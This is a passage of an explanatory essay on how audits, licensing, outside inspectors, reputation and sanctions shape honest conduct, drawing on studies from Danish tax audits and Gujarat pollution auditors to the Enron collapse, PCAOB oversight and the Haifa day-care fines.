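Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, tested how audits and the threat of audits affect tax reporting in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

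In Denmark, tax evasion was close to zero for income that a third party had reported and substantial for income that only the taxpayer had reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest. People who had been audited or who received a threatening letter declared more self-reported income, but they did not change what they declared of the income that third parties had already reported.

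Character alone would not explain why Danes were so much less honest about one kind of income than the other, even if Denmark's low overall rate of evasion suggests that they are unusually honest about tax. Dishonest people might tend to choose work that pays in cash. That would explain some of the difference, but not the effect of the letters, because the authority chose the recipients at random.

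Like the Udaipur photographs, third-party reports turn hidden action into a record that someone can check later. Most employers gain little by lying about an employee's wages. But an employer and employee can both gain by agreeing on an unrecorded cash payment, which leaves no report. Even a thorough audit may miss such a payment, so the true rate of evasion was probably higher than the audits showed.

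### Conduct that nobody is checking

Monitoring one kind of conduct did not make others worse in Udaipur, but it may have in Indonesia. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a clearer case of harm from a smaller experiment. The researchers hired students to identify euro coins, and in some groups they checked the work and penalised mistakes. Checking improved accuracy only when the penalties were harsh, but it made students substantially less punctual whatever the penalty. About 10% of participants stole coins, whether or not their work was checked.

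The multitask argument doesn't explain the lateness very well. If the students had neglected punctuality to concentrate on accuracy, the effect should have been stronger when mistakes cost more. They may have disliked the checks and felt less obliged to arrive on time.

Monitoring may also change who stays in a job. Cai, Luo and Wang, in *Money or Monitoring* (2025), randomly varied how closely a Chinese car manufacturer monitored its new workers and how large a signing bonus they received. Managers gave closely monitored workers better performance ratings, but those workers were more likely to quit. Workers who received bonuses worked longer hours and quit less, but did not perform significantly better. A firm that looked only at the ratings would overlook the cost of replacing the people who left.

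Other recent studies found little benefit from closer monitoring. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) found that digital surveillance in an online labour market had no significant effect on performance on average. However, workers did less when the employer introduced or removed surveillance without explaining the decision in terms of their earlier performance. *Not Incentivized Yet Efficient* (Fenizia and Kirchmaier, 2025) found that public-sector staff without performance incentives were 12% more productive when they worked from home, mainly because they had fewer distractions. Neither work quality nor absenteeism explained the gain.

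These results are compatible with the large effects in Udaipur. Teachers there had been absent almost half the time, so checking attendance could improve it a lot. Checking people who already do the job reasonably well can improve much less, and may still annoy them. *Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) describes a firm that, after an experiment in its stores, abolished a checklist that staff considered demeaning and kept another that helped them coordinate production.

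### Work that outsiders cannot judge

A photograph can prove that a teacher came to school, but not that a doctor chose the right treatment. Even patients who recover may not know whether the treatment was right, because many illnesses go away on their own. Banerjee and colleagues cite research that found no evidence that people can tell where they will get good care. In the Udaipur survey, fewer than a quarter of visits for treatment were to public facilities. Most people went to private practitioners or traditional healers, who charged more and often had no qualifications.

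Societies have mainly dealt with this problem by having experts judge other experts. Under *licensing*, nobody may practise without approval from the state or a professional board, which sets the training and examinations and can later withdraw the licence. The examinations test whether practitioners can do the work, and the threat of losing the licence gives them a reason to do it properly.

A licence can be a large bond. Suppose a doctor earns £50,000 a year more than she could in any other job and has 20 years left until retirement. Her licence is worth £1 million to her, ignoring interest. If neglecting a blood test carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it, the expected loss would be £1,000, more than enough to make an hour's extra work worthwhile. But boards generally withdraw licences for gross or repeated misconduct, so the chance that a single neglected test will end her career is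 close to zero, and the threat of losing her licence gives her little reason to do the extra work.

A competent person can still neglect the work, so examinations don't fill this gap. The nurses in Udaipur had finished secondary school and a year and a half of training but were away from their posts more than half the time.

A 2015 White House review of licensing across a wide range of occupations reported that most studies had found no improvement in quality or public safety, while prices were often higher. Many of these studies compared stricter rules with looser ones in occupations where mistakes do limited harm. They give reason to doubt that requiring more training hours makes better hairdressers, but they do not justify letting unlicensed people perform surgery.

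Members of a profession often sit on its licensing board, and professions also discipline their own members through hospital committees and codes of conduct. This is called *self-regulation*. Colleagues can recognise bad work and are often in the building when it happens, but they also have reasons to keep quiet. A surgeon who reports a colleague may lose a friend and a source of referrals, and may damage the hospital's reputation. In a 2009 survey of American doctors, 17% said they had direct knowledge of a colleague who was incompetent to practise, and about a third of those doctors had not reported the colleague.

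Self-regulation therefore shares some weaknesses with the nurses' time clocks, since the people with the information can choose not to use it. Still, two-thirds of the doctors with such information had made a report, so self-regulation does uncover cases that no patient would have noticed. A survey can't show how many of those reports led to action, or how many doctors behaved better because a colleague might report them.

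*Malpractice law* lets an injured patient sue without waiting for the profession to start a case, and other doctors testify about what reasonable care required. Patients have a strong interest in suing but often don't know they have a claim. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed about 30,000 hospital records from New York State in 1984, estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. At that rate, even if every claim succeeded, the penalty needed to deter carelessness would be more than 50 times what a doctor gains by it. Most doctors also carry insurance that pays the damages, so they personally lose mainly time, peace of mind and reputation.

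Most of the claims that the Harvard researchers traced came from patients whose records showed no negligence. If these claims succeed, they weaken deterrence, just as punishing honest clerks by mistake does. Even if they fail, defending against them is unpleasant, and doctors can protect themselves by ordering tests that patients don't need. This is the multitask problem again, because a missed diagnosis may lead to a lawsuit but an unnecessary scan rarely does.

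A principal who can't judge the work can sometimes judge whether the agent has a motive to do it badly. A chapter in *Whom Can We Trust?* reports interviews and focus groups on trust between doctors and patients under *managed care*, in which American health insurers control costs by influencing treatment. One concern it discusses is a perceived conflict of interest when doctors prescribe medicines or order laboratory tests. Doctors have a reason to order too many tests if they earn a fee for each one, and too few if they get a bonus for keeping costs down. A salary removes both reasons but doesn't give doctors a reason to think harder about the patient, which still depends on their own motives or on colleagues.

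### What contracts leave out

Even a principal who understands the work perfectly can't write all of it into a contract. Some situations occur to nobody in advance, like the herbal powder that Ann's sister brought from abroad. Others are foreseeable but too numerous to list. And some requirements are easy to write but hard to enforce, because a court couldn't establish whether the agent had met them. A contract can require an ambulance to arrive within ten minutes. It can also require the crew to use good judgement, but the principal could rarely prove that the ambulance company had broken that clause.

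*Outsourcing Public Services*, a research survey, draws on a 1997 argument by Oliver Hart and colleagues. A private firm that provides a public service keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong incentive to cut costs. Some savings come from better organisation. Others come from lowering quality in ways the contract doesn't rule out. Economists call such a contract *incomplete*. A public manager on a fixed salary has less reason to look for either kind of saving.

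Ambulances in Stockholm County provide unusually good evidence of what outside monitoring achieves and what it misses, because it was practically a matter of chance whether a patient got a publicly or privately owned one. *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) found that the private ambulances cost less and did better on the measures in their contracts, such as response time. But their patients had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years. Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that this amounted to 420 additional deaths a year, and present evidence that the private firms saved money by employing less qualified staff.

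Anyone who judged the service by its contracts would have preferred the private firms. The researchers could see the difference only because they followed patients for years after the journey, and no ambulance company's pay depended on how patients fared in those years. Outsourcing doesn't always have this result. When Swedish municipalities bought elderly care from outside providers, mortality and injuries fell.

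One response is to write better contracts. Stockholm has since changed its requirements for ambulance companies and brought more expertise into its bidding process. Tyrefors leads IFN's *Procure Better* project, which investigates whether these changes solved the problem or whether some services are unsuitable for outsourcing, however carefully the contract is written. A contract could require more experienced crews, since a court can check qualifications, but firms could then try to save money on whatever the contract left unspecified, such as rest between shifts.

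Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest changing the job instead. A principal can give the easily measured tasks to one agent, with strong rewards, and the rest to another agent on fixed pay, so that the rewards don't draw anyone away from unmeasured work. This isn't possible if the tasks are inseparable, as when a paramedic has to be both fast and careful with the same patient. A principal can also restrict what else agents do during working hours. An employee on a fixed wage earns no more by working hard, so a profitable sideline would be especially tempting. A salesperson on commission needs fewer restrictions, because they lose commission when a sideline takes time away from selling.

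None of these methods makes an agent care about the unmeasured part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for fixed pay depends on the assumption that people take some pleasure in work and will do some of it without further reward. Ann's builder works 40 hours for a flat fee because he doesn't mind working 40 hours, and he divides them as she wishes because he has no reason not to. If he did only what he was specifically paid for, he wouldn't build the kitchen at all for a flat fee, and he would build it badly for a bonus.

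Teacher attendance in Udaipur gives a rough idea of how much work this willingness can account for. In the comparison schools, where teachers lost no pay for missing a day and none lost their jobs, they still came 58% of the time. Paying teachers by the day raised attendance to 79%. The photographs showed that teachers had come, but how well they taught was still largely up to them.

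## Who makes the overseers reliable?

The time clocks in Udaipur recorded which nurses had stayed away, but the officials who were supposed to dock their pay excused them. Those officials were agents too. The charity and the patients depended on them to apply the penalties, and could do nothing to them if they didn't. Models of deterrence usually leave this problem out. They assume that the auditor at Ann's bank reports every theft he discovers, and that the merchants' judge at a medieval fair keeps honest records.

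Suppose instead that the auditor takes bribes. A clerk caught stealing £100 faces a sanction of £2,000, so he would pay up to £2,000 for the auditor's silence. If the auditor settles for £1,000, a thief with a 5% chance of being caught loses only £50 on average, so stealing £100 is profitable again. The bank can hire an inspector to watch the auditor. If the inspector discovers one bribe in five, the auditor must stand to lose at least £10,000 to have a reason to refuse a £2,000 bribe.

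Rare checks with heavy penalties, meant to deter clerks cheaply, give a clerk who is caught more reason to bribe the auditor. If the bank checks only 1% of transactions and raises the sanction to £10,000, the clerk would pay up to £10,000 for silence, and the auditor must stand to lose £50,000 by accepting. The bank still has to find an honest inspector to check the auditor.

### Shapiro's paradox

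In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, the sociologist Susan Shapiro (1987) argues that modern societies face this problem everywhere. She uses "trust" more broadly than Hardin does, to mean any arrangement in which a principal gives an agent money, authority or responsibility in return for an uncertain future benefit, however the two feel about each other. Trust is *impersonal* when the principal has no social tie to the agent and can't specify, observe or judge the work. Ann's dealings with the bank clerk are an example.

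People enter such arrangements because the alternatives are poor. They can avoid agents, but savings kept at home earn no interest. They can deal only with people they know, but the local banker usually represents a huge corporation that may merge or change hands. They can spread their risks, but a bank that sells its loans to others has less reason to lend carefully. They can write contracts, but nobody can negotiate with everyone they rely on in a single day, from the water treatment plant and the cereal company to the reporters on the evening news and the maker of their sleeping pills.

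Societies therefore supply what Shapiro calls guardians of trust. The table gives some of her examples.

| Kind of guardian | Examples | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural rules | Directors must look into a company's worth before approving a takeover | A reporter prints a statement he knows is a lie, because the conventions of news writing don't let him refute it himself |
| Entry restrictions | Licences, examinations, accreditation | Swindlers seek licences, because official approval attracts customers |
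| Policing by specialists | Surprise inspections, company auditors, kosher inspectors, bond-rating firms | The people under inspection often pay the inspector |
| Insurance and bonds | Deposit insurance, malpractice cover | Insured agents become careless, or the insurer can't pay |

These guardians know more than the people they protect, use their own discretion and work out of sight, so they have much the same opportunities for abuse as the agents they check. An accounting firm, for example, may get half or more of its revenue from one client. Shapiro calls it "corporate suicide" for such a firm to report that the client's accounts are false, since it would probably lose the client.

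Guardians also give swindlers something to imitate. In one kind of fraud, swindlers tell investors that "Fidelity Fiduciary Guaranteed Trust Insurance, Inc." will cover any losses. The insurer has no assets, its logo resembles the logo of the federal agency that insures bank deposits, and the swindlers often run it themselves. Even cautious investors fall for this, presumably because they have learned to look for insurance.

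When a guardian fails, people usually appoint another one, who is also an agent. Shapiro writes that people rely on trust to guard the guardians.

Even honest guardians can make agents less useful. People hire experts because they can't direct the work themselves, so rules that leave an expert no discretion defeat the purpose. Rotating staff breaks up conspiracies but also wastes experience. Shapiro quotes the sociologist Donald Cressey, who told accountants that controls strict enough to prevent embezzlement would leave very little business to protect. She also mentions critics' suspicion that portfolio insurance, a way of limiting losses on shares by trading stock-index futures, made prices more volatile. Her article came out in November 1987, a month after a stock-market crash that an official inquiry partly blamed on portfolio insurance.

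Shapiro shows that each layer of oversight creates new opportunities for abuse, but not that these lead to more abuse than the layer prevents. She admits to painting in very broad strokes, and asks why people so rarely take the opportunities she describes. Finding out whether another layer helps would require comparing similar agents with and without it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues made such a comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The state pollution board certified the auditors and could decertify any who filed false reports, but each factory chose and paid its own. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average,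 less than the required measurements usually cost. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

The researchers and the board randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit.
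- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, and they put 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. They didn't stop altogether, since they put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

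Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at factories under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come from the new system attracting firms that were already more honest. Auditors reported the truth more often when their income no longer depended on pleasing the factory.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than those in the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Water pollution fell, but air pollution did not change significantly. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the highest readings are capped.

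The worst polluters made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits the way the board punished factories, which gave only the dirtiest much to fear from more honest reports. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

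The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Without the repeat measurements, auditors could pocket the higher fee. If auditors weren't assigned at random, they would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random.

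Shapiro would ask who checked the engineering colleges. The colleges had little reason to lie because the rules assigned them to a different class of factory, so they could not expect work from the factories they measured. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer. Over two years, though, the extra oversight made the auditors considerably more honest. The researchers tentatively estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

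### Arthur Andersen and its regulator

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor. AI companies likewise often choose their outside reviewers. In financial auditing, the best-known failure of this arrangement involved Enron, a Texas energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Enron had used partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts.

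Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other services. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived losing Enron. But Enron was the main client of the partner in charge of the audit, whose career depended on keeping it. When Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's own technical standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

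Other overseers failed too. Large American audit firms reviewed one another's quality control, and Deloitte's favourable review of Andersen came out weeks after Enron went bankrupt. The main rating agencies, which bond issuers pay, rated Enron's debt as investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy.

Andersen's penalties went from mild to fatal. In 2001 it paid $7 million, much less than it earned from Enron in a year, to settle charges over its audits of another company, Waste Management. The following year a jury convicted it of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed and tens of thousands of people who had never worked on Enron had lost their jobs or moved to other firms. The collapse left only four very large audit firms,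 so prosecutors would now find it harder to threaten one of them with the same fate.

In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, told Congress that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. The United States thus adopted the equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements but let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. Random assignment would cost more here, since an auditor needs time to learn a large company's books, though Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments could last several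 years.

The new regulator soon provided an example of Shapiro's paradox. Its confidential list of audits to inspect was valuable to the firms because they could tidy up those files in advance. Former PCAOB staff who had joined KPMG, one of the remaining four, obtained such lists with the help of someone still at the regulator. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included using this information to alter past audit work.

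The PCAOB also answers to the SEC, which appoints its board and must approve its budget and standards, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025) reports that the budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, with pay cuts of 52% for the chair and 42% for the other board members. Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's consent. The board also plans to focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This saves effort, but it makes a penalty less likely for careless auditors whose clients happen not to fail.

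The PCAOB has also dropped a layer of oversight before it took effect. A standard adopted in 2024 would have required firms that audit more than 100 public companies a year to bring in outsiders to oversee their quality control (CPA Practice Advisor, *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*). The board has since voted unanimously to remove the requirement in response to concerns about cost and practicality (Ho, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, supported the removal in a letter (CAQ, 2026). The rest of the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

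The lost requirement might have achieved little, because the audit firms would have hired the outsiders themselves, much as Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors. The latest inspections of the six largest firms showed better results (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Audits may have improved, but a more lenient inspector would also find fewer faults.

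### Who pays for enforcement?

A few large audit firms have a lot at stake in the PCAOB's decisions, so they follow its proposals closely and write to it, while millions of investors each have only a little at stake. The PCAOB had an office to speak for investors, but *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board was planning to close it.

Enforcement is a *collective good*, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose 100 shopkeepers each lose £50 a year to thieves, and a guard who costs £1,000 would halve the losses. The guard would save them £2,500 in total, so they should hire one. But if each £10 contribution buys a hundredth of the guard's time, it prevents £25 of theft and saves the contributor only 25p. Self-interested shopkeepers therefore leave the payment to others, and nobody hires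 the guard. Social scientists call this a *second-order* problem, because it arises from trying to solve the original problem of cooperation, which here is theft.

Toshio Yamagishi tested whether people would pay for enforcement anyway. For *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), he put people into 48 groups of four. Members decided how much of their money to give up to benefit the rest of the group. In some groups they could also pay into a punishment fund that fined whoever had given the least. Yamagishi varied how large a fine a given amount in the fund would produce.

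Many people did pay into the fund, and cooperation rose when the fines were large. People who had scored low on a questionnaire about trust gave less to the group than high scorers when there was no fund, but paid more into the fund when there was one. Yamagishi argued that low scorers wanted everyone to cooperate but didn't expect others to do so voluntarily, so they were more willing to pay for a system that would make others do their part.

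This is encouraging for people who want to build institutions among distrustful strangers. But the second-order problem is fairly mild in groups of four. If £1 in the punishment fund makes a group £3 better off, each of four members gains 75p, so a contributor loses only 25p. In a group of 1,000, each member gains less than a penny, so the contributor loses almost the whole pound. Governments avoid this by collecting taxes, but then someone has to make the tax collectors reliable.

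### Small contributions and strong incentives

The behavioural scientist Julien Lie-Panis thinks that reputation can stop this regress. *The social leverage effect* (2024), written with three colleagues, presents a mathematical model of how, which he explains for general readers in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*. In the model, people in a large community play a repeated trust game, where reputation can't prevent cheating that is too tempting or too hard to observe. People can also contribute to an institution that detects and punishes cheating. Reputation can make them contribute, provided that contributing requires little sacrifice and is easy to see.

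Lie-Panis's example is the shared forests of Japanese villages in the Tokugawa era. Each household could use certain zones at certain times, but nobody could tell who was cutting wood out of season. The villages hired "detectives" who patrolled on horseback and could demand cash and sake from offenders.

Suppose a villager can gain £30 by taking wood illegally, but would lose £100 worth of future cooperation if the neighbours found out. Without detectives, they find out 10% of the time, so the expected loss is £10 and the villager takes the wood. Now suppose the village asks each of its 100 households for £5 at a public meeting. Everyone would notice a refusal, and the household would lose the same £100 worth of cooperation, so they all pay. If the village uses the £500 to hire detectives who raise the chance of discovery to 40%, the expected loss from taking wood rises to £40, which is more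 than the £30 gain, so the villager doesn't take it.

In general, let *V* be the value of a good reputation, *c* the contribution, *q* the chance that others notice a refusal to contribute, *G* the gain from cheating, and *p* the chance of discovery once the institution is working. Reputation can support the institution, and the institution can prevent cheating, if

*qV* ≥ *c* and *pV* ≥ *G*.

The village's detectives may also impose fines, which would be added to *pV*. Without fines, detectives who raised the chance of discovery only to 20% would not deter a theft worth £30, because the expected loss would be £20. The scheme would also fail if a good reputation were worth only £60. Everyone would still pay the £5, but a 40% chance of losing £60 is an expected loss of £24, which is still less than the gain from theft. Lie-Panis argues that institutions "work best precisely where they're needed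 least", because people must be patient enough to value future cooperation, and they are more likely to be patient when they are materially secure.

The numbers don't account for whether the detectives were honest. A villager caught with stolen wood would pay a detective up to £100 to keep it quiet. Lie-Panis replies that there were few detectives and everyone could see them, so watching them was much easier than watching every household. He cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities with long-lasting shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems honoured vigilant monitors and could easily dismiss lazy ones. He describes air safety in the same way. Supervisors check the mechanics, airlines check the supervisors, national authorities check the airlines, and elected officials answer for the authorities. At each step there are fewer people to watch, and what they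 do is easier to see.

Reputation can keep overseers reliable only if their failures are visible, and it isn't enough for the overseers themselves to be well known. A plane crash makes headlines within hours, but a bad audit can go unnoticed. Andersen was one of the best-known firms in its trade, yet investors didn't learn that its audits of Enron were bad until Enron was collapsing. In Gujarat, everyone involved knew that the auditors were generally unreliable, but nobody could say which readings were false until the colleges repeated the measurements. For such work, someone has to make its quality public before reputation can hold the overseer to account.

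### Offices that check one another

James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, argued in *Federalist* 51 (1788) that officials should have both the power and the motive to resist one another. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A president who wants to keep the powers of his office will veto a law that takes them away, and legislators who want to keep theirs will refuse him money. This protects the public even if neither side cares about the public's interests. Because each side checks the other, Madison's arrangement doesn't need a final overseer who is reliable without being watched.

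In *A State of Trust* (1998), Margaret Levi, who also co-wrote *Cooperation Without Trust?*, argues that people are more willing to comply with a government when its institutions make its promises credible and its procedures seem fair, and when they believe that others are doing their share. A government whose courts can stop officials from stealing tax money may therefore need fewer tax inspectors. Rival offices alone are not enough on this account, because citizens must also be able to see that the restraints work, for example when courts rule against the government.

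Madison's system works only if the offices don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose three offices each have a 20% chance of going along with an abuse of power. If they decide independently, all three will do so less than 1% of the time. If the same party controls them all and they act together, the chance is 20%. Enron's overseers had a similar weakness, since its auditor, its lawyers and the rating agencies all earned fees from the company.

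Lie-Panis describes an early failure of the American system. In 1798 a Congress controlled by the Federalist Party made it a crime to criticise the government, and Federalist prosecutors jailed newspaper editors and an opposition congressman. President John Adams, who signed the law, and the judges who tried the cases were also Federalists. The three branches of government were separate, but their members had little motive to resist one another.

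Checks can also stop officials from doing useful work. William Ruckelshaus, who headed the US Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1980s, complained that Congress wrote environmental laws assuming the agency would administer them unfairly. Shapiro quotes a newspaper editorial arguing that these inflexible laws kept Ruckelshaus from protecting the environment in more sensible ways. It can also be hard to say how independent an overseer should be. Congress originally allowed the SEC to remove PCAOB members only for serious misconduct. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that this gave them too much protection from the president, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will. This makes them more answerable to elected officials, but it also makes it easier for an administration that wants weaker audit regulation to replace them.

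The election of 1800, which Adams lost to Thomas Jefferson, ended the Federalists' prosecutions. Federalists in the House of Representatives tried to use a technicality to keep Jefferson out, and some state governors prepared their militias, but Adams left office peacefully. Lie-Panis treats this as evidence that checks and balances also depend on unwritten norms of restraint, because no constitution can foresee every way of abusing it.

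## Do sanctions weaken trust or support it?

Lie-Panis thinks checks and balances fail unless officials sometimes restrain themselves when no rule makes them. Most institutions need some willingness to act without being forced. If outside incentives weaken that willingness, an institution may lose as much in voluntary effort as it gains in compliance. Economists and psychologists call this weakening *crowding out*.

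Sanctions can also change what other people believe about an agent's motives without changing the motives themselves. A principal who sees an agent behave well under threat of punishment may conclude that only the threat keeps the agent honest. Researchers often discuss this effect on beliefs together with the effect on motives, but the two have different causes, and the evidence for them comes from different experiments.

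### Minimums and threats

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one player, the agent, 120 points. The agent could give some of them to another player, the principal, who received double the amount given. The principal first chose whether to require a minimum or leave the agent free to give nothing. A selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so a principal who expects selfishness should impose the minimum. Agents stated what they would give in each case.

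| Minimum available to the principal | Average given if the principal imposed it | Average given if the principal did not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Imposing a minimum of 5 halved the amount the principal could expect to receive. With a minimum of 20, the loss almost disappeared because the higher minimum forced selfish agents to give more. Most of the agents who gave less when a minimum was imposed said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

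Research on trust games suggests why a sign of distrust might offend people. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe a game in which people could keep $5 or pass it to a stranger, who would then have $20 and could return $10 or keep everything. In one study, participants put the chance of getting money back at only 45% on average, yet they wanted at least a 62% chance of winning before they would stake $5 on a lottery with the same prize. Based on these answers, only 30% should have passed the money on, but 64% did. Dunning and colleagues think people feel they ought not to insult a stranger's character by withholding trust, which a principal does openly by imposing a minimum.

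If this is right, control should do less harm when the agent doesn't have to take it personally. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, found that control did less harm when it was not aimed at one particular agent, or when it protected something the principal already owned. An audit of every till in the bank meets both conditions, because it singles out no teller and protects the bank's own money.

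The effect has been replicated, but in a weaker form. FORRT's online record of replications lists a repeat of *The Hidden Costs of Control* by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) and classes its outcome as mixed. They ran the low and medium minimums again with four groups of students and found that control made some agents less generous, but the loss was usually too small to cancel what the minimum gained from selfish agents. For example, if half of the agents would freely give 40 points and the rest nothing, the average is 20. A minimum of 10 raises the selfish half to 10, so the principal loses overall only if the generous half cut their gifts below 30.

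Threatened fines produced a similar reaction in a trust game. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, gave each player 10 units of money and tripled whatever the investor sent to the trustee. The investor also named an amount to be returned. In one condition, the investor could threaten in advance to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less than that amount, and in the other, no fine was possible. The players were anonymous and each pair played once, so a selfish trustee would return nothing without the threat and at most 4 units with it.

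| | No fine possible | Investor threatened a fine | Investor chose not to threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Average sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Average returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Returned, as a share of the tripled amount | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Investor's final earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Threats of a fine lowered returns most when investors asked for more than a fair share. Both players end up with the same amount if the trustee returns two-thirds of the tripled sum. Investors who asked for more than that got back 22% of the tripled sum if they threatened a fine and 60% if they didn't. Those who asked for two-thirds or less got back 35% with a threat and 43% without, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

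Investors chose whether to threaten a fine, and those who did not also sent more money, which trustees tend to reward. Fehr and Rockenbach adjusted for this and still found that the threat reduced returns by about 4.6 units. But across all 45 pairs in which a fine was possible, trustees returned about 8.2 units on average, slightly more than the 7.8 they returned when it was not. Making the fine available hurt the investors who threatened it and helped those who visibly declined to, but it did not make trustees less reliable overall.

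When Fehr and Rockenbach showed the results to 50 new investors, 34 still threatened the fine, apparently because they wanted cheats to suffer even at a cost to themselves.

Resentment is probably not the whole explanation. When other experimenters chose at random which trustees faced a fine, the trustees responded to the threat in much the same way. A trustee facing a fine of 4 units also knows exactly what it costs to keep 20, and some trustees may decide to pay.

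### Fines at day-care centres

The best-known example of people deciding to pay comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied in *A Fine is a Price*. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children for no extra pay. The contract gave the closing time but no penalty for missing it. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later, the centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

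| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres, and it stayed high for the four weeks that the researchers kept counting after the fine ended.

The usual explanation is that once the fine was introduced, parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting thought of the extra time as a service they were paying for. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, describe this as turning care into a commodity. The price was also attractive, since a babysitter cost between 15 and 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

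Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't require a change in anyone's sense of duty. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and a manager might have refused to keep their child. Their model assumes that some managers are strict enough to expel a child, while others would never do more than charge a fine. A parent who sees a manager introduce a fine concludes that the manager is lenient. This fits the gradual rise in lateness over the first few weeks, as parents tested how much they could get away with. It also explains why cancelling the fine didn't reduce lateness, since parents still believed the manager was lenient.

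We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right, and the answer matters for anyone designing a penalty. If the fine weakened parents' sense of duty, a manager should be wary of fines in general. If it only showed them that nothing worse would happen, she could avoid the problem by making clear that a child might still lose their place if the parents were repeatedly late. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness.

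Financial penalties can also reduce misconduct. The teachers in Udaipur came to work much more often once they lost pay for being absent. They had often stayed away before the scheme, so it had less voluntary good conduct to displace. The pay at stake was also a much larger share of their income than the 10-shekel fine was of a parent's.

### Giving the rule the credit

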